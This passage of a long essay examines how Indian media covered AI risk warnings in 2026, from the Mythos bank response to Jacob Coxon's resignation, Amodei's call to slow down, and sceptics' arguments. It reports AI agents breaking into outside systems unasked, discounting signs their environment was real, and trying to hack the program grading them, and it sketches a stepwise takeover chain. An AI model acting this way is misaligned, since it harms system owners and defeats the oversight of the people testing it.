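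Some reporters confused Nilekani's and Amodei's warnings. Singh (2026), in *Nilekani and Amodei on building India as the use case capital*, attributed the "train wreck" comparison to Amodei, and Voice&Data (2026) attributed to him a prediction of resistance like the backlash against globalisation. Singh also wrote approvingly that the conversation had "steered clear of the typical AGI rhetoric" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks). A reader of either account would have thought that jobs were Amodei's main concern.

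Other reports did mention control. Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) reported his caution about safety, predictability and control towards the end, and Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026) put it after the economic gains. Both companies on stage, Infosys and Anthropic, were selling those gains, and they had become partners that week. Amodei wondered aloud whether AI could help India grow by 20 or 25 per cent a year, and Nilekani said he would be happy with 10 per cent.

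Nilekani also announced a coalition, including Anthropic, Google and the Gates Foundation, that would publish 100 "diffusion pathways" by 2030, each a kit for repeating a successful project elsewhere. He said that an AI farming service had taken nine months to set up in Maharashtra but three in Ethiopia. At the afternoon session he said that a cattle-health application for Amul, a dairy cooperative with 3.6 million farmers, had launched about five weeks after Modi suggested it. These are better examples than the abandoned chatbot that Mila Samdub had found the year before, but they show how quickly the services started, not whether farmers kept using them or earned more.

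### Mythos and the banks

In April Anthropic released a preview of Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including flaws unknown to the software's makers. On 23 April India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the heads of banks to discuss the model. Her ministry and the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had already been assessing the danger, according to Business Today's *Mythos threat*.

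*Mythos impact* (Surabhi, 2026) reported that the ministry wanted banks to secure their systems before customers or deposits were harmed. Banks were also told to report suspicious activity immediately to CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, while officials worked on a system for sharing threat information in real time, according to EnterpriseAM's *India pushes banks to fortify cyber defenses*. Outlook Business' *Sitharaman flags Mythos AI cyber threat, directs banks to boost defences* reported that Sitharaman put the chairman of the State Bank of India in charge of the industry's joint effort and said India was consulting other countries.

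According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In*, the official message was that the risks were unprecedented but the systems remained secure. A month later, officials were still checking how secure the systems were. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported on 27 May that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were among the companies testing their software against Mythos, and that Infosys was preparing fixes for Finacle, its widely used banking program. State-owned banks had begun to spend more on security, according to the OECD's *Indian Banks Boost Cybersecurity Amid Threats from Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a machine-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents.

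This was a much stronger reaction than any extinction warning had produced in India, but it was about security, and the reports don't show that Mythos made the fear of extinction more respectable. Ministers and bankers were worried about thieves and hostile states using a capable tool, and about deposits and customer data. They could take these risks seriously without believing that an AI system might pursue aims of its own, or that anyone would die.

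A columnist in The Indian Express came closest to connecting the two. In a passage excerpted by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the columnist called Mythos "the nuclear version of generative AI", but added that this was not because it would destroy the world tomorrow. The columnist meant that the model's existence had changed the conditions of security and trust, and that other companies would soon build the same thing with less restraint.

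Mythos weakens one part of the development-first reply. Indian speakers had treated frontier AI as a matter for other countries, but Indian banks changed their plans within the month in response to a model trained in California. The government also acted before any reported attack on an Indian bank. Its response still fits Chaudhuri's account of the government's preferences, because the ministry told Indian banks to defend themselves and imposed no new rules on the companies that build such models.

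### June: a party quarrel and a withdrawal

In June an interview Amodei gave to Bloomberg became a political story in India. Bloomberg had asked him about a photograph at the summit for which the guests joined hands with Modi, but Amodei and Altman, former colleagues and now rivals, did not hold each other's hands. Amodei explained that the event was "extremely disorganized".

Congress, the main opposition party, circulated the clip. Its spokesman Abhishek Singhvi said that AI at the summit had stood for "Artificial Image Management". Amit Malviya, who runs the BJP's information technology department, accused Congress of using an edited video, and the BJP said the edit had removed Amodei's clarification that such things were common at AI summits, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls India's AI Summit 'disorganized'*. The criticism of the summit had some basis, since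 Nolan had described hours of gridlock, an exhibitor whose devices were stolen, and a university that presented a Chinese robot dog as its own. But the parties were arguing about the summit's organisation and image, and their quoted remarks did not address Amodei's warnings about AI.

At the bottom of the same article, Sunil reported news with larger consequences for India. The Trump administration had cited national security in ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline entirely. It had received no official reason, but understood that the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System".

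Sunil described shock around the world, particularly in Europe. It is unclear how Indian ministers, banks or technology companies responded. The order gave them a reason to worry about access to American AI, a concern that is separate from safety and could work against it. A government that fears losing access may decide to build its own large models quickly, whereas fear of the models themselves would make it want fewer companies racing to build them.

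Incidents that summer came closer to what Russell had described. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems four times during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but an error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Nobody had told them to attack those targets. The Indian Express covered similar cases at Google that month under the headline "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI".

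The word "breakout" suggests a loss of control, and it had not come up in the finance ministry's dealings with the banks. But one headline cannot show how the Indian press as a whole reacted to the incidents, and it is unknown whether any minister or bank drew a lesson from them.

### Nilekani in August

At the India Policy Forum, an economics conference, Nilekani repeated his advice that India should lead in applications and leave the contest over chips and large models to others. Free Press Journal's *India Can Become Global AI Use-Case Capital, Not Just Chip Hub* (2026) reported his prediction that models, computing power and data centres would become commodities, so most of the value would lie in what people built on top of them.

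The June order casts some doubt on that prediction, because buyers of a commodity can usually find another seller, and for more than two weeks nobody outside Anthropic could use its two newest models. Nilekani could fairly reply that an older or freely downloadable model would be good enough for a farming service.

He also expanded on his February prediction that white-collar workers would become resentful. He said that large companies with highly structured work were the most exposed to automation, and that new jobs might come from "a million companies employing one person each". The newspaper's account of the speech contains nothing about Mythos, the withdrawn models or catastrophic risk.

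## September to December 2026: how news desks reported the calls to slow down

On the evening of 8 September 2026, California time, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He said the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press admitted their fear in private. *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), put his audience at more than 100 million people overnight.

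Two current Anthropic employees publicly backed him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said senior employees were generally the most concerned.

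In February, Stuart Russell had told AFP in Delhi what the heads of AI companies said to him in private, but nobody could check his account. Now employees were saying something similar in public. Their posts are strong evidence of what people inside Anthropic believe, but weaker evidence of the danger itself, since Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. One of his two reasons was that, since about the summer, AI had become good enough at building its own successors to speed up progress drastically. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

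The second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking other people's computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

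His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

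Amodei thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. That is a reasonable objection to using a pause for experiments. But the pause letter had also called for shared safety rules and outside audits, which researchers could study without a powerful model, and the first two steps of his own plan look much like those requests.

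Amodei also asked for less than Coxon did. Coxon had written that a solution might need a temporary ban on improving what models can do, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". On CNN that weekend Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal software blog, paddo (2026) objected that Amodei had accepted Coxon's account of the problem but proposed the opposite remedy, and that agreeing had "cost nothing and changed nothing". The first objection is largely fair, but the second is too harsh, because a company that lets outsiders watch its training has given something up.

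Sam Altman wrote on X that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave his support too. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all publicly backed a slowdown in the same weekend. In 2023, Musk had signed the pause letter and the other three had signed the extinction statement.

### The first day in India

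In the United States, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how the odds of an AI catastrophe had suddenly become a question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. In India the story also quickly reached people who do not read English. Coxon's posts appeared on the morning of 9 September, Indian time. By 2.44 that afternoon the technology site tech2 had published a report in English, *AI to kill humans?* (Sriram, 2026), which opened with the killer robots of science-fiction films and included a summary labelled as AI-generated. Nineteen minutes later the website of the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) published a report with the headline, translated here, "AI could kill humans in another ten years: Anthropic researcher's sensational warning".

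Punjabi Jagran published *ਇਕ ਦਹਾਕੇ ’ਚ ਇਨਸਾਨਾਂ ਲਈ ਕਾਲ ਬਣ ਸਕਦੀ AI* (2026) that evening. The headline means that AI could become *kaal* for humans within a decade. *Kaal* can mean death or famine, and the site's English version of the headline mistranslated it as famine ("AI could become a famine for humans").

The Telugu and Punjabi headlines both wrongly put the deadline at ten years. Coxon had said "by the end of the decade", which in September 2026 was at most a little over four years away. The editors may have confused his words with Hubinger's, since Hubinger did speak of the next decade. The English title of the Telugu page has the correct date. Both outlets also called the warning "sensational", but in Indian-language news the word usually means that something has caused a stir, so it need not mean that the editors disbelieved the warning.

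Two English-language magazines focused on the odds of extinction. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* led with Hubinger's estimate and his admission that nobody had a clear solution. According to the summary of Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, some experts inside the labs "privately fear" a double-digit risk of extinction, though Hubinger had already posted his figure publicly on X. A January column in Open had expressed impatience with "doom-mongers", but this article was a news report by the magazine's staff.

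The most ambitious early piece in Hindi was Amar Ujala's explainer *क्या एआई इंसानों को ही खत्म कर देगा* (2026), by Riya Dubey of the newspaper's special desk. The headline asks whether AI will wipe out humans and why an Anthropic researcher's claim has worried the world. In the summary, Dubey promised to set out what the researcher had said, how Anthropic had replied, and what leading experts had previously warned of. The newspaper gave the subject some prominence. On 10 September, a strip of ten stories at the top of the same page included another on the resignation, titled "AI's blind race", alongside reports of blasts in Saudi Arabia and Iran, a ferry fire in the Philippines and floods in Nepal.

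### How would it kill people?

In an article in The Hindu in June 2023, a professor of AI wanted the signatories of the extinction statement to clarify how extinction could happen. In September 2026 editors put that question in their headlines. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* (2026) appeared on 10 September and was probably wire copy, since the illustration came from the Wall Street Journal. According to the line under the headline, AI could wipe people out "even if all the bots want to do is make paper clips".

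This refers to a well-known thought experiment in which someone tells a very capable machine to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns everything it can reach into paper clips or factories, including whatever people need to live. The machine doesn't hate anyone. The example illustrates the argument that almost any aim could be dangerous in a powerful enough system, and does so much better than a film robot, but it can make the fear sound silly to a reader who sees only the one line.

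Among Malayalam reports, Mathrubhumi's *എഐ എങ്ങനെ മനുഷ്യരെ കൊല്ലും?* (2026), published by the paper's technology desk on 12 September, promised the fullest explanation. Its headline offers five dangers and an account of how AI would kill humans and how that would lead to extinction. About three hours earlier, the same desk had published a report on a warning that humans could face extinction within three years. That report's headline attributes the call for quick controls to an OpenAI safety expert, probably Marcus Williams, who is named in the article's keywords. Its summary connects the alarm to the arrival, over the previous few months, of models more powerful than any before them.

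Two days later Mathrubhumi returned to Coxon and reported his comparison of building superintelligence to summoning an alien. Jagran's *'हम किसी एलियन को बुलावा दे रहे'* reported the same comparison in Hindi at about the same time, and cited Altman, Musk and Geoffrey Hinton as others who were worried. The comparison helps readers see why people might not be able to control a cleverer mind, but it doesn't explain what that mind would do to them, or why.

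The New Indian Express published the clearest account, an Associated Press report, on 14 September. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) divided the doomsday scenarios into two kinds. In one, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself ends up controlling people. In the other, a rogue state or criminals misuse AI, for example to create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. These are the two branches of the usual argument, and the report explained both clearly enough for readers new to them. Its reference to "two former Anthropic safety researchers" was less precise, since it apparently included Coxon, whose job had been to make models more capable.

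Other reports were more about the slowdown than the danger. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*, on 13 September, was copy from the Indian agency ANI with a San Francisco dateline. ANI assembled it from posts on X, Amodei's essay and a CBS interview in which he said there was no need to panic or "shut it all down". The dangers appear in a sentence from the essay that lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) was question-and-answer copy from AFP. It listed competition, the American government's reluctance and geopolitics as the obstacles. This was useful because Indian columnists had objected in 2023 that nobody could enforce a pause, and the AFP report treated enforcement as a serious problem but not as the end of the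 discussion.

| Report (September 2026) | Language | Origin | The danger, as the headline, summary or opening text gives it | Section of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amar Ujala, 9–10 | Hindi | Original | AI could wipe out humans | World |
| Hindustan Times, 10 | English | Probably Wall Street Journal | A machine that only wants to make paper clips | World |
| Mathrubhumi, 12 | Malayalam | Technology desk | Extinction within three years | Technology |
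| Mathrubhumi, 12 | Malayalam | Technology desk | Five dangers | Technology |
| Free Press Journal, 13 | English | ANI | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism | Technology |
| The New Indian Express, 14 | English | Associated Press | AI takes control, or people misuse it | Technology |
| Deccan Chronicle, 14 | English | AFP | Risks arising from what the technology can do | Technology |
| Mathrubhumi, 14 | Malayalam | Technology desk | Like summoning an alien | Technology |

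The Hindi and Malayalam reports in the table came from the papers' own desks, and the English ones came from agencies or, probably, a foreign newspaper. Cost may be part of the reason, since an English site can paste in agency copy while a Malayalam desk has to write its own text anyway. A desk's byline doesn't mean that its reporters spoke to anyone, since they could have written these articles entirely from posts on X and foreign reports.

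### "Suddenly" worried

On 13 September, Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026) promised to explain why Amodei, Altman and Musk were worried about superintelligence. Four days later, the paper returned to the question in *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?* (2026). Mathrubhumi's summary of five dangers similarly claimed that companies which had until then discussed only the benefits of AI had changed their minds.

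The heads of the AI labs had warned of the danger well before September 2026. Altman called AI an existential risk in Delhi in June 2023, and Hindustan Times reported in January 2026 that Amodei was "doubling down" on the risks. Their call for a slower pace was new, but they had kept building AI for more than three years after signing a statement about extinction.

The word "doomsday" could also mislead because Amodei's most detailed example was a hijacked internet and a very large bill, which would be a catastrophe but not the end of humanity. It was Coxon and Hubinger who had talked about everyone dying.

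Jagran's digital desk covered CNN's interview with Amodei in Hindi on 13 September, under the headline *क्या AI सच में इंसानों को मार सकता है?* ("Can AI really kill humans?"). Jagran reported him as saying that people should pay less attention to odds of 10% or 20% and more to the choices that the industry and society are making, because the right path makes disaster much less likely. One of the highlights at the top of the article said that he had now told "the whole truth".

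Amodei, who had reasons to present the matter this way, told CNN that Coxon considered Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the industry as a whole. But Coxon's first post had said of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Jagran's summary of Coxon's claims quoted other posts and left that one out. The article also gave his audience as more than 1.5 crore (15 million), about a tenth of the figures in the American reports, so the desk may have meant 15 crore.

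Free Press Journal followed on about 17 September with *Meet Jacob Coxon*, a profile by its own web desk of the man behind the warning. ANI's copy four days earlier had been about the chief executives.

### The missing Indian question

None of the headlines or summaries of these reports addresses what the warnings meant for India. Most of the websites filed the story under world news or technology. Punjabi Jagran put Coxon's resignation in its national section, but its headline and summary are about Coxon and his claim.

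When Anthropic released Mythos in April, reporters wrote about Indian banks because the finance minister had called the bankers in. They had no such meeting to report in September, but Amodei's essay raised many questions for India. A swarm that took over the internet would interrupt UPI payments in India too. His second step is for labs in democratic countries to set limits on progress, and India, the most populous democracy, has no frontier lab, so it is unclear what say it would get. Slower progress at the frontier would also affect Nandan Nilekani's use-case strategy. Reporters could have put any of these questions to a minister or to someone at Infosys, which had been Anthropic's partner since February.

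### Television

Amodei made much of his case on American television, to Anderson Cooper on CNN and to CBS News Sunday Morning. Jagran and ANI wrote up those interviews for Indian readers. It is unknown which Indian anchors discussed the warnings, or whether any English or Hindi channel debated them. Andhrajyothy credited its Telugu article to ABN, the name of its sister television channel, but the credit does not show that the channel broadcast the story.

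This gap matters because a prime-time debate could have reached many people who never saw the newspaper reports, and could have treated the subject very differently.

### November: free will and a delayed model

In the United States, Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both argued for keeping humans in charge. Amodei denied that he wanted to surrender human free will and accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He said that AI must answer to democracy, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

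This dispute was about people choosing to give control to AI, whereas most extinction warnings are about AI taking control against people's wishes. People might give up control for good reasons, but this could leave them just as powerless if they were later unable to take it back. Narendra Modi's promise at the Delhi summit to keep the command in human hands bears more directly on this question than on the one Russell had raised there, because a government can decline to give up control voluntarily.

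On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed five principles for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. By then Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, as he had promised in September.

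The delay was the first time a frontier lab had announced it was holding back a training run for reasons like those in the pause letter. It was short and applied to only one company, whereas the letter had asked every lab to stop for six months.

It is unclear how Indian newspapers and channels reported the quarrel over free will or the delayed model. The dated news reports on Coxon and the September essay cluster between 9 and 17 September, and opinion writers continued the argument into October. Indian attention may have peaked during those nine days, or the coverage from those days may just be the easiest to find.

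## September and October 2026: the sceptics and the suspicion of self-interest

Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of Infosys, gave the bluntest Indian answer to the September warnings. Business Today's *'AI ending humanity is nonsense'* (2026), published on 20 September, quoted him saying that people in "elite frontier labs" were making these statements. "Who knows what the reasoning for that is," he added. Other sceptics who spoke or wrote that week were also impatient with the warnings, but they argued differently. One of them, the cybersecurity executive Pankit Desai, did not deny the danger.

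The verdict "nonsense" needs a supporting argument. Sikka's remark about the labs is about the speakers rather than the technology, and it is hard to check because it hints at a motive without naming one.

Sikka takes AI's capabilities seriously. During a sell-off in Indian software shares that February, Business Today (2026) quoted him on the automation of repetitive software work: "That disruption is real." In another interview that year, with NDTV, he used the word "nonsense" about a different idea, that God had reserved AI for "a chosen few" who could dictate how it works. He wanted India itself to develop every layer of the technology. He said "We have done this before" about setting guardrails, which he described as a matter of people learning about AI and making up their minds.

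So Sikka may object less to the idea of danger than to a few companies telling everyone else what to think about it. But the precedent he relied on is weak for extinction, because people learned to make cars and medicines safer from accidents that most of them survived. Sikka also has his own stake in AI, since he founded Vianai Systems, which sells it to businesses.

### The creators as arbiters

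S. Prasannarajan (2026) criticised the power of AI lab heads in *Alarmist Intelligence*, a column for Open dated 18 September. He mocked Amodei as the "philosopher-king of AI" and the lab heads as gods who had discovered that their creation might kill everyone. He compared their talk to the political and religious movements that had promised heaven and produced terror. The difference this time, in his view, was that "the doomsayers are the creators themselves". He wrote that they had not given up their divinity and that "they alone will be the arbiters" of how far the machines may go. In January, another Open column had admired Amodei as "not a doomsayer".

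All of this could be true even if AI really is about to kill people. The sceptics are still partly right to complain about who decides. Under Amodei's plan, the labs themselves would agree on the speed limits, and outside evaluators with an employee's access probably couldn't halt a training run.

However, the column gives no reason to prefer the existing arrangement, in which the same few men decide everything and go faster. Someone who dislikes so few people making the decisions should want a public regulator with the power to refuse, and Altman asked for something close to that in Delhi in 2023.

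The novelist Arundhati Roy was ruder about the industry. In *Apocalypse Now and Then*, an essay published on 15 October under a line calling AI "capitalism's final destination", Roy (2026) suggested that the initials stood for "Actual Idiocy". She renamed recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei fears most, "Recursive Snowballing-Idiocy". The first harm she described was to language. Professors now distrust their students' essays and publishers investigate new writers, and she feared that a species that could no longer tell who was speaking would forget who it was. That would be a loss to all of humanity, but not the one Coxon had in mind.

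### What the labs could gain

Sikka did not specify a motive. Other critics, in India and abroad, have named three: publicity, rules that burden rivals, and a higher price for shares. Each charge concerns conduct that leaves evidence, so it can be tested.

| Charge | What would strengthen it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Marketing plans built on the warnings, or sales that rise after each one | Warnings that continue while customers leave or legislators propose bans |
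| Rules that burden rivals | Lobbying for rules that exempt the largest labs | Support for limits that bind the largest labs first |
| Share sales | A higher valuation after each warning, and silence once the shares are sold | Decisions to delay or withhold profitable models |

In the American magazine Fortune on 9 October, Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings serve as publicity, because a company that says its product could end the world is also telling customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful. A week later in the same magazine, Messer (2026) went further in *The death of humanity*, writing that everyone who tells the extinction story "is selling you something". The technology writer M. G. Siegler (2026) observed in *AI's "No Fate" Future* that the fear of death also helped the companies by making public complaints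 about data centres look trivial.

Messer's "everyone" is too strong. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, and Siegler's column links to a report of a similar post by someone leaving Google DeepMind. Departing employees may still own shares in the company, so resigning does not prove they have no stake in its success, but it is an unlikely way to promote the company's products.

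The warnings have also attracted proposals to restrict AI development, which is some reason to doubt that the companies wanted only to impress customers. In *Is 'Superintelligence' Really Coming For Us*, an article for the Indian technology site Sify, Madgula (2026) described a British bill on superintelligence and an American bill that would ban the development of smarter-than-human systems and pause other advanced research until new safety rules were ready.

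Nandan Nilekani made the charge about rivals in 2024, when he called the "doomsday prophets" protectionists. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for licences and audits more easily than a start-up in Bengaluru. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made a personal version of the charge against Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported the claim attributed to Huang that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the whole industry. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", though his denial doesn't settle whether it is true. Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that want to develop AI faster.

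The details of the proposed rules are better evidence about motive than the denials. A ceiling on how capable any model may be would hurt the leading companies, because everyone behind them could catch up, whereas a limit on how fast models may improve would keep them ahead if it applied equally to everyone. Amodei asked in September for a slower pace, which sounds more like the second rule, and sceptics can fairly point out that it would suit Anthropic.

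Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed him, although they compete with him and with each other. Their support does little to settle the charge of self-interest. A rule can't give each company an advantage over the other three, but it could benefit all four at the expense of newcomers. An agreement among competitors to slow down is also what a cartel would want, whatever the reason for it.

The timing of Anthropic's share sale gives the last charge some force. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, had filed confidentially to go public. Days later the company suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its peers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Critics had long accused it of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg described as "hyping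 its own products as so good that they're bad".

A lab gives up nothing by proposing a slowdown that depends on everyone else's consent, and the proposal may well have impressed investors. But if Stuart Russell was right in Delhi, investors would fire a lab head who slowed down alone. Outsiders should therefore watch whether labs actually slow down.

The record on that test is mixed. Anthropic kept building through the summer and autumn. It then let in outside evaluators and, at the end of November, delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. A company is unlikely to accept such a delay purely as advertising, but one preparing to go public could afford it.

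### How far a motive can take the argument

If the critics are completely right about the motive, a lab head's warning is not evidence either way about the danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and believes that a lab head would issue a warning 80% of the time if it were real but only 20% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a warning raises the reader's estimate from 5% to about 17%. But if self-interest would lead the lab head to issue a warning 80% of the time in either case, the estimate stays at 5%.

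The numbers are invented, but the result does not depend on them. A reader who learns that the lab heads had a motive to warn should return to the estimate they had reason to hold before the warnings. To lower it further, a critic would have to show that lab heads are more likely to warn when the danger is false than when it is real. Sikka may therefore be right to suspect the labs, but his suspicion falls well short of justifying the word "nonsense".

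Samrat X and Sharma (2026), two writers at the Delhi news site Newslaundry, reached much the same position without the arithmetic in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published on 21 September. They sorted the public into people who agree that AI may kill everyone, people who think "Musk et al are out to fool us all", and people who don't know. They then added a fourth group for people who believe both that AI bosses may be fooling everyone and that AI may kill everyone, because the two "are not mutually exclusive".

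This is the best single answer to the charge of self-interest in the Indian press that autumn. It also turns the suspicion into an argument for outside inspection, because if the heads of the labs are willing to mislead people for money, they are the wrong people to certify that their own models are safe. An Indian reader's distrust of Amodei is therefore no reason to leave Anthropic alone.

Samrat X and Sharma were less careful about their evidence for the danger itself. They listed the endorsements from Altman, Musk and Hassabis, added Coxon and Hinton, and found a "broad consensus" among leading academics and company heads that superintelligent systems may be built and may then turn on people. But if the company heads may be lying, their endorsements can't be counted at full value a few lines later, and without them the list is much shorter. Hinton, whom they quote from the BBC, thought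 a 10% chance "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to give a sensible one. The consensus also leaves out well-known researchers who disagree, including Yann LeCun and B. Ravindran, who voiced his disagreement three days after the article appeared.

### Ravindran's "long set of decisions"

Ravindran heads the department of data science and AI and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras. He gave the most substantial technical objection of the period in an interview with the news site Rediff on 24 September. Warrier (2026), in *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, quoted him as saying there was no "clean path from AI development to human extermination". He explained that "a long set of decisions" had to come before anything was "actuated in the real world". Engineers use "actuate" to mean making a physical thing move in response to a signal. A model produces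 text and code, and on this view somebody has to connect that output to a valve, a vehicle or a laboratory.

Earlier Indian arguments that such a threat was implausible relied on other premises. Shashank Reddy pointed in 2017 to how little the machines could do, and LeCun told his Indian audiences in 2024 that clever entities do not necessarily want to dominate. Ravindran's own view had been closer to Reddy's nine months before. In *'TCS Hiring 2 Bus Loads Of Kids Every Year Won't Happen'*, Warrier (2025) quoted him predicting that the hype about superintelligent frontier models would slow down because he did not think they could deliver "to the extent of the hype", though he said that AI was already delivering in search and coding.

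That forecast looks poor given what frontier models achieved in 2026. The September argument is stronger because it does not depend on the models being weak. Even a very capable system would be harmless, or nearly so, if it had no way to act on the world.

One way to spell out the decisions and events he may have had in mind is this:

1. A company builds a system much more capable than present ones.
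2. Someone connects it to networks and gives it tools.
3. It pursues an aim that nobody intended.
4. It gains money and computers, and nobody takes them away.
5. It finds a means of mass physical harm, through machines or through people.
6. People notice too late, or can't respond.

If each item has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of under 2%. If each has a 90% chance, the total is 53%. At 68% each, it is about 10%, the figure that Hinton found not unreasonable. A long chain is therefore compatible with an alarming estimate, and the phrase "no clean path" does not establish how likely the outcome is.

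The items also depend on one another. A system able to find a means of mass harm would probably also be good at acquiring money and avoiding notice, so multiplying the chances as if they were independent can make the total look too small. Other routes to the same outcome would raise the total. Still, someone telling a vivid story about machines and pathogens can easily forget how many things have to go wrong, and Ravindran was right to go through it slowly.

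His objection also answers warnings about accidents much better than warnings about misuse. If a criminal group uses AI to spread a disease, people still have to make many decisions before an outbreak happens, but those people want it to happen.

### Agents that already act on networks

AI companies now sell agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision by running programs, opening accounts and sending messages. The agents' behaviour in 2026 is the obvious test of Ravindran's claim, at least for the part of the chain that takes place on computers.

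Madgula wrote that OpenAI did not immediately realise its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and treated the break-in as the one documented fact in a month full of noise. "Whatever containment worked, it wasn't foresight," Madgula wrote. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins in which even the network connection was a mistake.

Before these break-ins, someone chose to run the agents and gave them tools. But nobody approved the attack on Hugging Face, because agents are meant to act without their users approving each action. After the initial decision to run them, the software made thousands of others. Ravindran's long set of decisions is reassuring only if people are making them.

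*The AI Slowdown debate is back* (2026), published in mid-September by the Delhi environmental magazine Down To Earth, drew the general lesson that companies find it increasingly hard to predict what their own systems will do "when given enough autonomy". The staff writers reported researchers' view that safety work must anticipate such behaviour before anyone deploys frontier AI at scale. Ravindran would probably not object, since he told Rediff that governments could set legal guardrails and clear rules on liability, but that the companies had to build the technology that imposes limits.

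Liability is useful for break-ins like these because Hugging Face can sue. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, but a company that has to pay for its small accidents has a reason to fix the faults that might cause a large one.

The July incident fits part of the chain, since agents with tools pursued an unintended target and their makers did not notice promptly. It does not show a system keeping money or computers against determined opposition, and it is not evidence about mass physical harm. The damage was small, and people did find out. Ravindran's doubt about extermination is reasonable when applied to the systems of autumn 2026.

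AI systems are increasingly able to affect the physical world, partly because people choose to let them. Hospitals, banks and power companies run on networks, and an AI agent with a bank balance can pay a person to do what it can't do itself. That person may not know what the job is for. It's fairly clear that AI can now act in these ways with fewer deliberate human choices than in 2023, though whether this could ever lead to everyone's death is a matter of judgement.

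Madgula also pointed out that nobody has a technical definition of superintelligence precise enough to say when it arrives, a point sceptics could use more than they have. The British bill defines superintelligence by its consequences, as a system capable of disempowering state authorities. To apply that definition, an inspector would need to know beforehand what a system could do to a government, and researchers have no reliable way to measure that. The vagueness is a problem for anyone drafting a ban, but less of one for the warning, because a system could be dangerous whatever it is called.

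### Desai on competition

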